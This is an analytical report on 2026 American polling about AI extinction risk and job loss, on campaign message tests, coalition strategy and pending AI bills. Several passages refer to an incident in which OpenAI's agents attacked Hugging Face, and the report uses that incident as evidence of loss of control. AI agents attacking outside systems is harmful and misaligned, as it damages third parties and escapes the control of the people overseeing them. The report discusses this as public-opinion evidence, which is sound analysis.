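In September, Politico published a much higher figure. Its pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%.

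The two polls set very different thresholds. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could consistently tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely and tell Politico that the risk is moderate. Imagine ten people who put the chance at 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The share who are worried depends on the question:

| Question | What counts as yes | Share saying yes |
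|---|---|---|
| Is extinction likely? | Above 50% | 20% |
| Is there at least a moderate risk? | 5% or more | 70% |
| Could it happen? | Anything above zero | 80% |

Real polls also produce high figures when they ask what AI "could" do. Government Technology cites an August 2025 poll in which 58% feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed. Respondents could agree if they thought the danger was only possible, and they may have had in mind something much less severe than extinction.

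News events may also have contributed to the gap between the two polls. The Argument finished its poll before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, while Public First began its poll five days after Coxon resigned with his warning. But 58% of people had already agreed with the "could" statement a year earlier. Within the Politico poll, lowering the threshold from "almost certain" to "moderate" raises the total by 46 points, more than the 36-point difference between the two polls, so the threshold could explain the whole gap.

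The poll is weak evidence that a sixth of Americans firmly expect AI to destroy humanity. Some people answer online surveys carelessly, and others may pick the strongest option to show that they are worried. The poll was also about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days after the Politico poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. People can fear this loss of control without believing that AI will cause human extinction. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% said that AI could get out of control.

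The answer options affect responses to milder questions too. When Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it did more harm and 9% said it did more good. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, 57% said the costs outweighed the benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Only 9% took neither side. A campaigner could use the NBC poll to claim that most Americans think AI is bad on balance, or the Gallup poll to claim that most do not.

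### Worried about extinction, voting on something else

The Argument also asked voters for their top two issues, and only 6% chose AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't think extinction likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
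| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These shares are rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to voters' priorities. Around two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI didn't think extinction was likely. They may have cared about jobs or data centres, or been enthusiastic about the technology.

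These voters say that extinction is likely, yet nearly all of them give priority to something else. This poses a problem for the argument that even a modest probability of extinction is enough to make AI a priority.

Part of the explanation is that a list of two issues has no room for AI when a voter is struggling with rent and medical bills, however worried they are about it. Jain suggests a different reason, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, which he considers the most exposed to AI so far. He expects opinion to move quickly once people feel the effects, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Earlier polls had shown that the ruling would be unpopular, but not how badly it would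 hurt Republicans.

Voters may also see no party worth voting for on AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that, of 2,140 adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Someone who thinks both parties would handle AI equally badly has little reason to base a vote on it, even if they think it is the most serious danger in the world. Theusch sounded resigned when he talked about AI's future: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

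Finally, many people have probably never thought much about the question before a pollster raises it. They may say that extinction is likely without changing any of their plans, so a high reported probability can overstate how firmly they believe it. The poll can't distinguish weakly held belief from resignation or more pressing worries, and all three are probably common.

### Did the summer of 2026 make AI a priority?

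Some polls let voters rate as many issues as they like instead of choosing only two. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh out of 16 issues, behind the economy at 84% but ahead of climate policy at 41%. The two-choice limit therefore explains some of the gap between how much voters worry about AI and how much priority they give it, but AI ranks fairly low even without that limit.

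*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (Ardent, 2026) reports similar results from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October. It also cites Gallup's October poll, which measured concern about building data centres, the facilities that house the computers running AI. *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* (UA.News) gives that poll's figure for the economy.

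| Poll | Measure of importance | AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | One of the voter's top two issues | 6% | — |
| Pew, published October | Very important to vote | 44% | 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues | 35% | 85% |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to vote | 30% (data centres only) | 50% |

AI's share is far higher in October than in June, but that doesn't mean its salience rose, because calling an issue very important is much easier than putting it in your top two. None of these results compares answers to the same question before and after the attack on Hugging Face or the September warnings, so they can't show whether either changed priorities. They do show that AI was still far from the top afterwards. In Gallup's poll, data centres came only one point ahead of climate change, the lowest-rated of the 11 issues.

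Open-ended questions may be the best test, since they don't prompt people to think of AI. Pew asked voters what they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that 29% named an economic concern. Government ethics came second with 9%, so AI got at most 9%. Still, AI was at least a recognised election issue by the autumn. NDTV also mentions a September Emerson College poll in which AI regulation was among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the war in Iran, jobs and petrol prices.

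In November's exit polls, CBS News asked voters to pick their top issue from a list. The economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

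Opposition to data centres only partly measures opposition to AI. Earlier CBS News polling suggested that people worried about the effects on the environment and local resources, and someone can object to a data centre for those reasons while using a chatbot every day. But voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also more opposed to data centres, so wider distrust probably plays a part. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor quoted by Ardent, said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Extinction risk isn't tied to a particular place, and most people who lose out on a job because of AI will never know that AI was the reason.

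People agree much more when pollsters ask what the government should do about AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents didn't have to choose between human control and protecting workers, so the survey doesn't show which matters more to the public.

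The same survey found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 8% too slowly. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and favoured a pause in development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. A Quinnipiac poll from 24 to 27 September, which Ardent cites, found that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

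People can endorse a rule in a poll without giving anything up, so these figures are a poor guide to how they will vote. Politicians who ignored the figures might lose few votes over AI while the economy and health care dominate elections. But if they did act, they would probably face little public opposition to the general idea, at least until the drawbacks became clear.

### Who is worried

Young adults have changed their minds the most. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since then, and was 52% in June 2026, because concern has risen in some age groups and fallen in others.

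| Age | More concerned, 2023 | More concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Gallup found an even sharper change among adults under 30. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

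Polls differ on whether young people are now more worried about jobs than older people. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Gen Z as the most pessimistic generation. In May, CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely to foresee job losses, and suggested that this might be because they were more familiar with AI. In June, Pew found hardly any difference by age among people under 65.

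The decline in junior hiring may explain part of young adults' pessimism. But Gallup also found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected job losses rose from 75% to 84%, although there is no good evidence that AI has displaced experienced workers in large numbers. News coverage and what people see AI do could worry both groups, whatever has happened to their own jobs.

Wider use of AI doesn't seem to have reassured the country as a whole. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, attitudes toward AI in Gallup's surveys became more negative. These are national totals, so they don't show that using AI makes anyone more worried. People who like AI may be using it more while people who avoid it grow more hostile.

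Fear about AI's effect on jobs depends less on education and income than the economics of automation might suggest. Office workers are more exposed to AI than most manual workers, yet Reuters found that fear for a job in the household was fairly even across education levels. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a poll of workers earning under $50,000 a year, in which 52% were fearful or unclear about how AI could affect their jobs. Low-paid workers may have good reason to worry even if their jobs are less exposed, since they probably have less money to fall back on.

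The parties differ more over how urgent AI is than over how dangerous it is. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. But 76% of Democrats in AP-NORC's survey thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Pew found that 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, as did 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

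Some of that 20-point gap has little to do with AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, and in Pew's survey they did so on 12 of the 16 issues. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and some of his supporters may follow his lead. But Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to human control of AI and to protecting workers.

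### AI researchers and people in other countries

In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%. That estimate is consistent with calling the risk at least moderate, as 63% of the public did in Politico's poll, but not with calling extinction likely, as 27% of voters did in The Argument's poll. Only 26% of the researchers gave a probability of 25% or more, so if "likely" means more than 50%, those voters are more pessimistic than at least 74% of the researchers.

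The public is also more pessimistic than AI experts about jobs. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 64% of the public and 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But experts can be wrong about the labour market, and people who work on AI may feel more secure than most.

Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. The question mentions neither jobs nor extinction, so the results can't show which worry Americans hold more strongly than others do. But they are a good reason not to treat American polls as a measure of world opinion, and South Korea's government may find voters much less receptive to either warning.

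## Which worry persuades people, and whether campaigners should combine them

Most Americans say they worry about AI, but few of them base their vote on it. Campaigners who want to change that have to decide what to talk about first. In message tests in the United States and Britain, warnings about jobs have been more persuasive than warnings about extinction. It is much less clear that warnings about jobs get people to do anything, or that a movement built on them would make extinction less likely.

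### Jobs near the top, extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey meant to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand regulation of AI, surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

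The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
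| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores average zero. A negative score means people found a message weaker than its rivals, not that it put them off. The scores also don't measure how much any message would achieve. The four messages might persuade 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of readers to sign a petition, or 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and people could rank them the same way in both cases.

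In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. One mental health message, about AI being a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two averaged zero. Awkward wording could have hurt existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the framing.

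Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction does badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI. The point about death fits their results poorly, because their focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and the children's theme did well. Weapons of mass destruction also beat existential risk. The more likely reason seems to be that people can picture a grieving parent or a bomb but not an AI takeover.

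The researchers are campaigners, and their results support the kind of campaign they recommend. But they also take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last.

Extinction also did poorly in a British trial, but environmental harm ranked above job loss. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, describes a preregistered experiment from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are probably relative to the top harm, since it scored exactly 100, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The Seismic test had no environmental theme, so environmental harm might have beaten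 jobs there too.

The post also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that collected more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. But the petition did stop the data centre, and people who can see a chance of winning have more reason to join.

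### What a real incident changed

Seismic ran its test nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held just after the attack. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. Engagious tested a script in favour of AI safety rules on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, then rewrote it and tested it again on 13 and 20 August.

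The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well. They grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general.

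These were small groups, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also made other changes to the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

Still, the result suggests that extinction doesn't have to come last. People may have rejected it in 2025 because the only evidence they were offered was the word of executives, whom many suspect of advertising their products. Repeating the Seismic test with a message about the Hugging Face attack would be an inexpensive way to check this.

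### From a compelling message to a signature

The best evidence on whether warnings about jobs lead to action comes from an experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). It involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

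In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how the statements changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

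Reading about job losses made people more likely to want the government to act, but no more likely to say they would act themselves. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did, partly because the link to the petition appeared only on the survey's last screen.

The effect on opinion didn't last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between people who had read different statements. This doesn't show that campaigns about jobs are futile, because one short text is far less exposure than a campaign that lasts for years.

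According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The experiment showed this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for warnings of job loss. It also can't show which worry works better, because none of the statements mentioned extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible reason why concern about jobs doesn't turn into action. People in their focus groups cared deeply about employment but rarely thought of their own job as a political matter, and often felt it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If this attitude is common, a message about job loss could beat others in a test and still be a poor basis for a movement. This attitude would also explain why job loss scored only 58 in Britain, where the lab asked about willingness to act.

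Telling people that the danger is close doesn't seem to help much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in a wide range of professions in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A fourth group got no date.

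Only the 2060 forecast produced a statistically significant increase in people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable. The difference could also be due to chance. With about 600 people in each group, three effects of similar size could easily fall on different sides of the threshold for significance. When the researchers combined the three groups, they found a modest increase in worry. No forecast meaningfully changed support for retraining or a basic income.

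In this experiment, an early date for AGI hardly changed what people expected or what they wanted the government to do, although campaigners tend to assume that someone who thinks AGI may come soon will want action now. Participants may not have believed the early date, since in March 2024 the earliest one was less than three years away.

The largest body of framing research on AI, which campaigners may be tempted to cite, hardly bears on this dispute because it didn't compare messages about job loss with messages about extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, group discussions and surveys with 8,255 Americans. Nearly all of them took part in survey experiments that tested messages about bias in AI, such as software that underestimates how much medical care Black patients need.

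Before the main experiments, the institute gave 250 people short definitions of AI. The two that worked best described it as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and they made people less likely to think of AI as sentient. This description helps explain how a hiring program can be biased, but it may also make it harder to believe that AI could escape human control, even though the argument for loss of control doesn't require sentience. Campaigns about different harms could therefore unintentionally undermine each other.

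### Is it honest to start with jobs?

Many campaigners have concluded that they should start with what people already care about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. He says extinction is his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to approach people who are worried about their children, their jobs or a data centre behind the school.

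Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives a different justification, calling such worries symptoms of one disease, the enormous and unchecked power that a few investors and executives are gathering. Others make the same case for a coalition. *We are fighting a shared battle* traces both existential and present harms to the AI companies, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends looking in unions, churches and town halls for people who fear concentrated power for their own reasons.

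Critics reply that people should say what they think. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the institute's president, Nate Soares, argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if speakers seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if speakers treat it as an obvious and serious threat. A commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, a forum post that calls for reframing AI safety, wrote that survival may be an unfashionable message, but "it's still the thing I care about".

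Soares's advice is compatible with the message tests, because Seismic tested short written messages and he is talking about conversations. Nobody has measured how much a speaker's confidence matters here. People who follow his advice and speak plainly also don't have to remember what they have told whom, an advantage that a message test can't measure.

Whether a campaigner can honestly start with jobs depends on what they believe. Someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people lose power as they lose work can honestly move from unemployment to loss of control, because they see the two as one argument. Someone who expects a sudden takeover, and thinks unemployment has little to do with it, can still honestly say that both dangers are real and that the same companies are responsible for both. But it would be dishonest for them to predict imminent mass layoffs they don't expect,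 or to hide that they are campaigning because they fear a takeover.

Raising jobs before catastrophic risks is not deceptive in itself. The script that worked for Engagious began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then covered the Hugging Face attack, catastrophic risks and the rules the campaign wanted. By the end, listeners knew everything the campaign was asking them to believe. That is very different from recruiting people to save their jobs and telling them a year later that the campaign is really about extinction.

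Potential allies have their own objection to an alliance. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, urges people who care about AI's real-world harms to resist "AI safety" as a political banner. He fears that an alliance would produce a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations without challenging the companies' demand for data. If he is right, labour and civil rights groups would supply most of the supporters for policies that mainly reflect their partners' priorities.

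### Would such a coalition last?

Leicht expects the alliance to change hands in the opposite direction. In early 2025, soon after the first AI agents went on sale, Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, predicted that jobs would crowd out every other question about AI. Voters notice when people around them lose work, they vote on it, and politicians have well-rehearsed ways of promising to protect it. People concerned with safety would then have three choices, and he saw a danger in each:

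- If they joined the defenders of existing jobs, they would find it harder to work with officials who favour the technology.
- If they sided with the technology's supporters, a backlash over jobs could sweep away safety rules as well.
- If they stayed out of it, no politician would have much reason to spend effort on their proposals.

In September 2025, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* went further and advised against a mass movement altogether. He argues that movements form around fixed demands, whereas the right safety policy keeps changing as the technology does. A movement that had organised around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with a demand that nobody could meet. Its success would also be hard to measure, because nobody can count extinctions that didn't happen. Road safety campaigners, by comparison, can count deaths and move on to speed limits if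 seat belts don't reduce them enough. Leicht expects that without such a measure, members would drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as hostility to big companies.

He also worries about authenticity. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand letters because they take them as a sign of what millions think. If politicians learn that wealthy donors organised the letters, they may also start to discount the public concern that already existed.

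McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the law will reflect the views of whoever has organised. Sherman points out that the quiet approach hasn't worked. These are good replies to anyone who would rather keep the public out of AI policy, but they don't show that a broad coalition would still care about extinction risk once it had power.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Leicht favours narrow groups that campaign on a single issue, and he lists labour among the possible issues. He holds up Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by working on legislation against AI-generated images of child abuse, as an example to follow. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him that a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety would be a mistake. They still disagree about whether someone should try to join the separate campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues think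 campaigners must keep linking each issue to the wider problem, or the gains will be shallow, while Leicht thinks this linking exposes each group to the others' mistakes.

Another weakness of a coalition about jobs, which Leicht doesn't emphasise, is that the government could satisfy it without making AI any safer. If displaced workers received generous pay and retraining, many would reasonably stop campaigning. If mass displacement hadn't happened by 2030, supporters might feel misled and be less inclined to believe the next warning.

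*Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a forum post about organising the staff of AI companies, drew a mixed response. One commenter argued that workers should be more cautious than managers, since they share the danger without receiving most of the profit, and that job security would make it easier to report safety problems. Others replied that unions serve their members, who might want an AI company to sell as much as possible, just as unions in the fossil fuel industry have interests that differ from everyone else's. Another concern in the discussion was that unions would have the least leverage when AI was most capable.

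### Which laws would it produce?

Workers and people worried about extinction want different things from the law. Workers need limits on how companies use AI, or compensation. Reducing the chance of a takeover requires limits on what developers build and better control of what they have built. The overlap is fairly small:

| Measure | Effect on displaced workers | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
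| Retraining or income support | Direct help | Little |
| Limits on replacing staff with AI | Protects some jobs | Little, if research continues |
| Safety tests before release | Little | Could catch dangerous systems |
| Duty to report incidents | Little | Gives earlier warning |
| Ban on building more capable AI | Prevents future losses, not those from existing AI | Large, if governments can enforce it |

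Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against everyday harms will also help protect against catastrophe. For example, a law prompted by chatbots' role in suicides might require tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which a regulator could later use against more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they warn that politicians could settle for parental controls instead.

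At least one precedent is encouraging. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recalls the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful posts on social media. Coverage focused first on harmful content, then on how companies design their platforms. The eventual Online Safety Act created a regulator with broad duties, and the government has since extended the law to AI chatbots. The post also acknowledges that a petition to repeal the act gathered more than half a million signatures.

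But this route works better for harm to children than for job loss. A safety test might catch a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, but it would find nothing wrong with an AI system that does an accountant's work well, because that system is doing what its makers intended. So although job loss did best in the Seismic test, it is poorly suited to producing the laws that Seismic hopes for. Harm to children came close behind and would be a better choice for someone whose real aim is safety regulation.

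Campaigners may be able to win moderate rules without persuading anyone that AI could cause extinction. Engagious found in July that participants supported all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems for risks, a requirement that labs report worrying incidents, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, and tighter controls on chip exports. But a slowdown or a ban would require people to give something up. They would probably want to know why, and saving jobs might not seem reason enough.

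### Using unrest to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, philosophers at the University of Oslo, think that job loss could be reason enough to take AGI seriously. They start by considering another way the world might be persuaded. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers whose model of how humanity might survive AI Vredenburgh criticised, suggest that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake, because accidents might frighten the world into banning research on dangerous systems. Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to let people come to harm for such an uncertain benefit. They add that a small accident may look like a fixable glitch, a large one may come too late, and an AI that behaves well until it is powerful would give no warning.

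They propose campaigning on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, labour movements could demand a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, perhaps with support from small businesses that also stood to lose. The ban would protect humanity from extinction almost as a by-product.

This works only if job losses come quickly. If they are gradual, some people find new jobs, governments placate the rest with concessions, and those left behind blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and suggest that, for now, people who fear extinction might support faster automation and oppose policies, such as a basic income, that reduce the harm from losing work.

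They acknowledge that large numbers of unemployed graduates might include some who would use AI to commit atrocities. They also acknowledge that economic collapse could raise the risk of war or bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree on. But they argue that slowing automation isn't feasible without a visible threat to workers, and that a ban only on using AI would let developers continue their research until the ban collapsed.

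The proposal's worst flaw is dishonesty. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that workers wouldn't trust people who had helped to automate their jobs. They suggest that one part of the AI safety community could speed up automation while another organised the workers. They concede that the plan could defeat itself if it became public, and it is already public because they described it in a journal article. A plan that depends on workers not hearing about it also treats them very badly, since they are the people it is meant to benefit.

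Their moral defence also has a gap. They argue that automation is an acceptable way to harm workers because it makes nearly everyone richer in the long run. But the plan is meant to stop AI's progress before most of those gains arrive, and until then it involves opposing the payments that would compensate those who lose out. Workers would suffer the harm without the benefit that is supposed to justify it.

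To last, a ban based on fear for jobs would require that fear to persist for decades. Governments would be tempted to lift it whenever unemployment fell or another country seemed to be getting ahead. Fear for jobs might also produce the wrong ban. An angry labour movement would probably want to stop companies from using the AI that was already taking its members' jobs, and Sterri and Skjelbred themselves think such a ban would let the dangerous research continue.

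So far, events have not matched their scenario. Displacement in the United States has mostly meant young people not getting hired and not knowing why, which is the kind of slow, private loss that they say prevents a movement from forming. Meanwhile, the attack on Hugging Face was the kind of accident they thought might never happen, and the August focus groups suggest that it can persuade people. This doesn't justify allowing accidents to happen, but campaigners can describe the attack without having caused it, whereas they would bear some responsibility for a wave of unemployment they had encouraged.

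### An experiment that would settle more of this

No published test compares jobs, extinction and a combination of the two by what people go on to do. A good one would randomly assign people to four groups: one that reads about jobs, one that reads about extinction, one that reads about both and one that reads about neither. Researchers would then count how many people in each group contacted their representative. Suppose the results were these (the numbers are invented):

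| | Nothing about extinction | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about jobs** | 3% | 3% |
| **Jobs** | 4% | 6% |

Reading about extinction has no effect alone, but it adds two percentage points among people who have also read about jobs. This would support Sherman. If the bottom right figure were 3% instead of 6%, mentioning extinction would be undoing what the message about jobs had achieved, and campaigners would do better to keep the two separate. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about immediate harms, which is mildly encouraging, but they measured opinions, not action.

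Three additions to the study would test the rest of the dispute. The researchers could tell half of each group at the start that the organisers' main concern is extinction. If these participants were as willing to act as the rest, campaigners could be open about their motive without losing support. Participants could also choose what to ask their representative for, such as income support or safety tests, which would show whether concern about jobs produces demand for the policies that reduce extinction risk. Finally, the researchers could ask everyone to act again six months later, to see who was still interested.

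The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each of four groups, or around 21,000 in all. Detecting a one-point difference between the effect of the extinction argument alone and its effect alongside the jobs argument would take about twice as many. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message experiments in Britain and the United States, planned for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions. At most 200 people would have seen each message. If a quarter of them acted, the margin of error on the difference between two messages would be more than eight points.

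Whether a coalition would hold together depends on what people do after they have met one another, which even a very large survey couldn't show. To find out, campaigners could pick a hundred similar towns, campaign about jobs in some, extinction in others and both in the rest, and follow them for a year or two. If the towns that began with jobs ended up asking only for retraining money, Leicht's fear that other causes would take over the movement would look justified. If they also asked for tests of frontier systems, that would be the best evidence yet that campaigning on other issues can build support for reducing extinction risk.

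## What each worry has moved governments and companies to do

Politicians and companies have been responding to both worries for more than a year. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills about AI catastrophe, jobs or both, but none of the major ones had passed. The heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Many of the enforceable limits in the United States came from states, union contracts and local votes on data centres, and many local voters were thinking about their electricity bills.

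| Measure | Main worry | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Catastrophe | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe | Require audits and incident reports | Introduced in June, under revision |
| White House accord | Catastrophe | Have auditors assess companies' safety | Signed in September, voluntary |
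| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Jobs | Make large employers report AI layoffs | Introduced in autumn 2025 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Jobs | Tax large technology companies to pay for training and benefits | Introduced by September |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Both | Stop construction until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and energy | Introduced in March |

If Congress hasn't passed the five bills by early January, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

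### Measures against catastrophe

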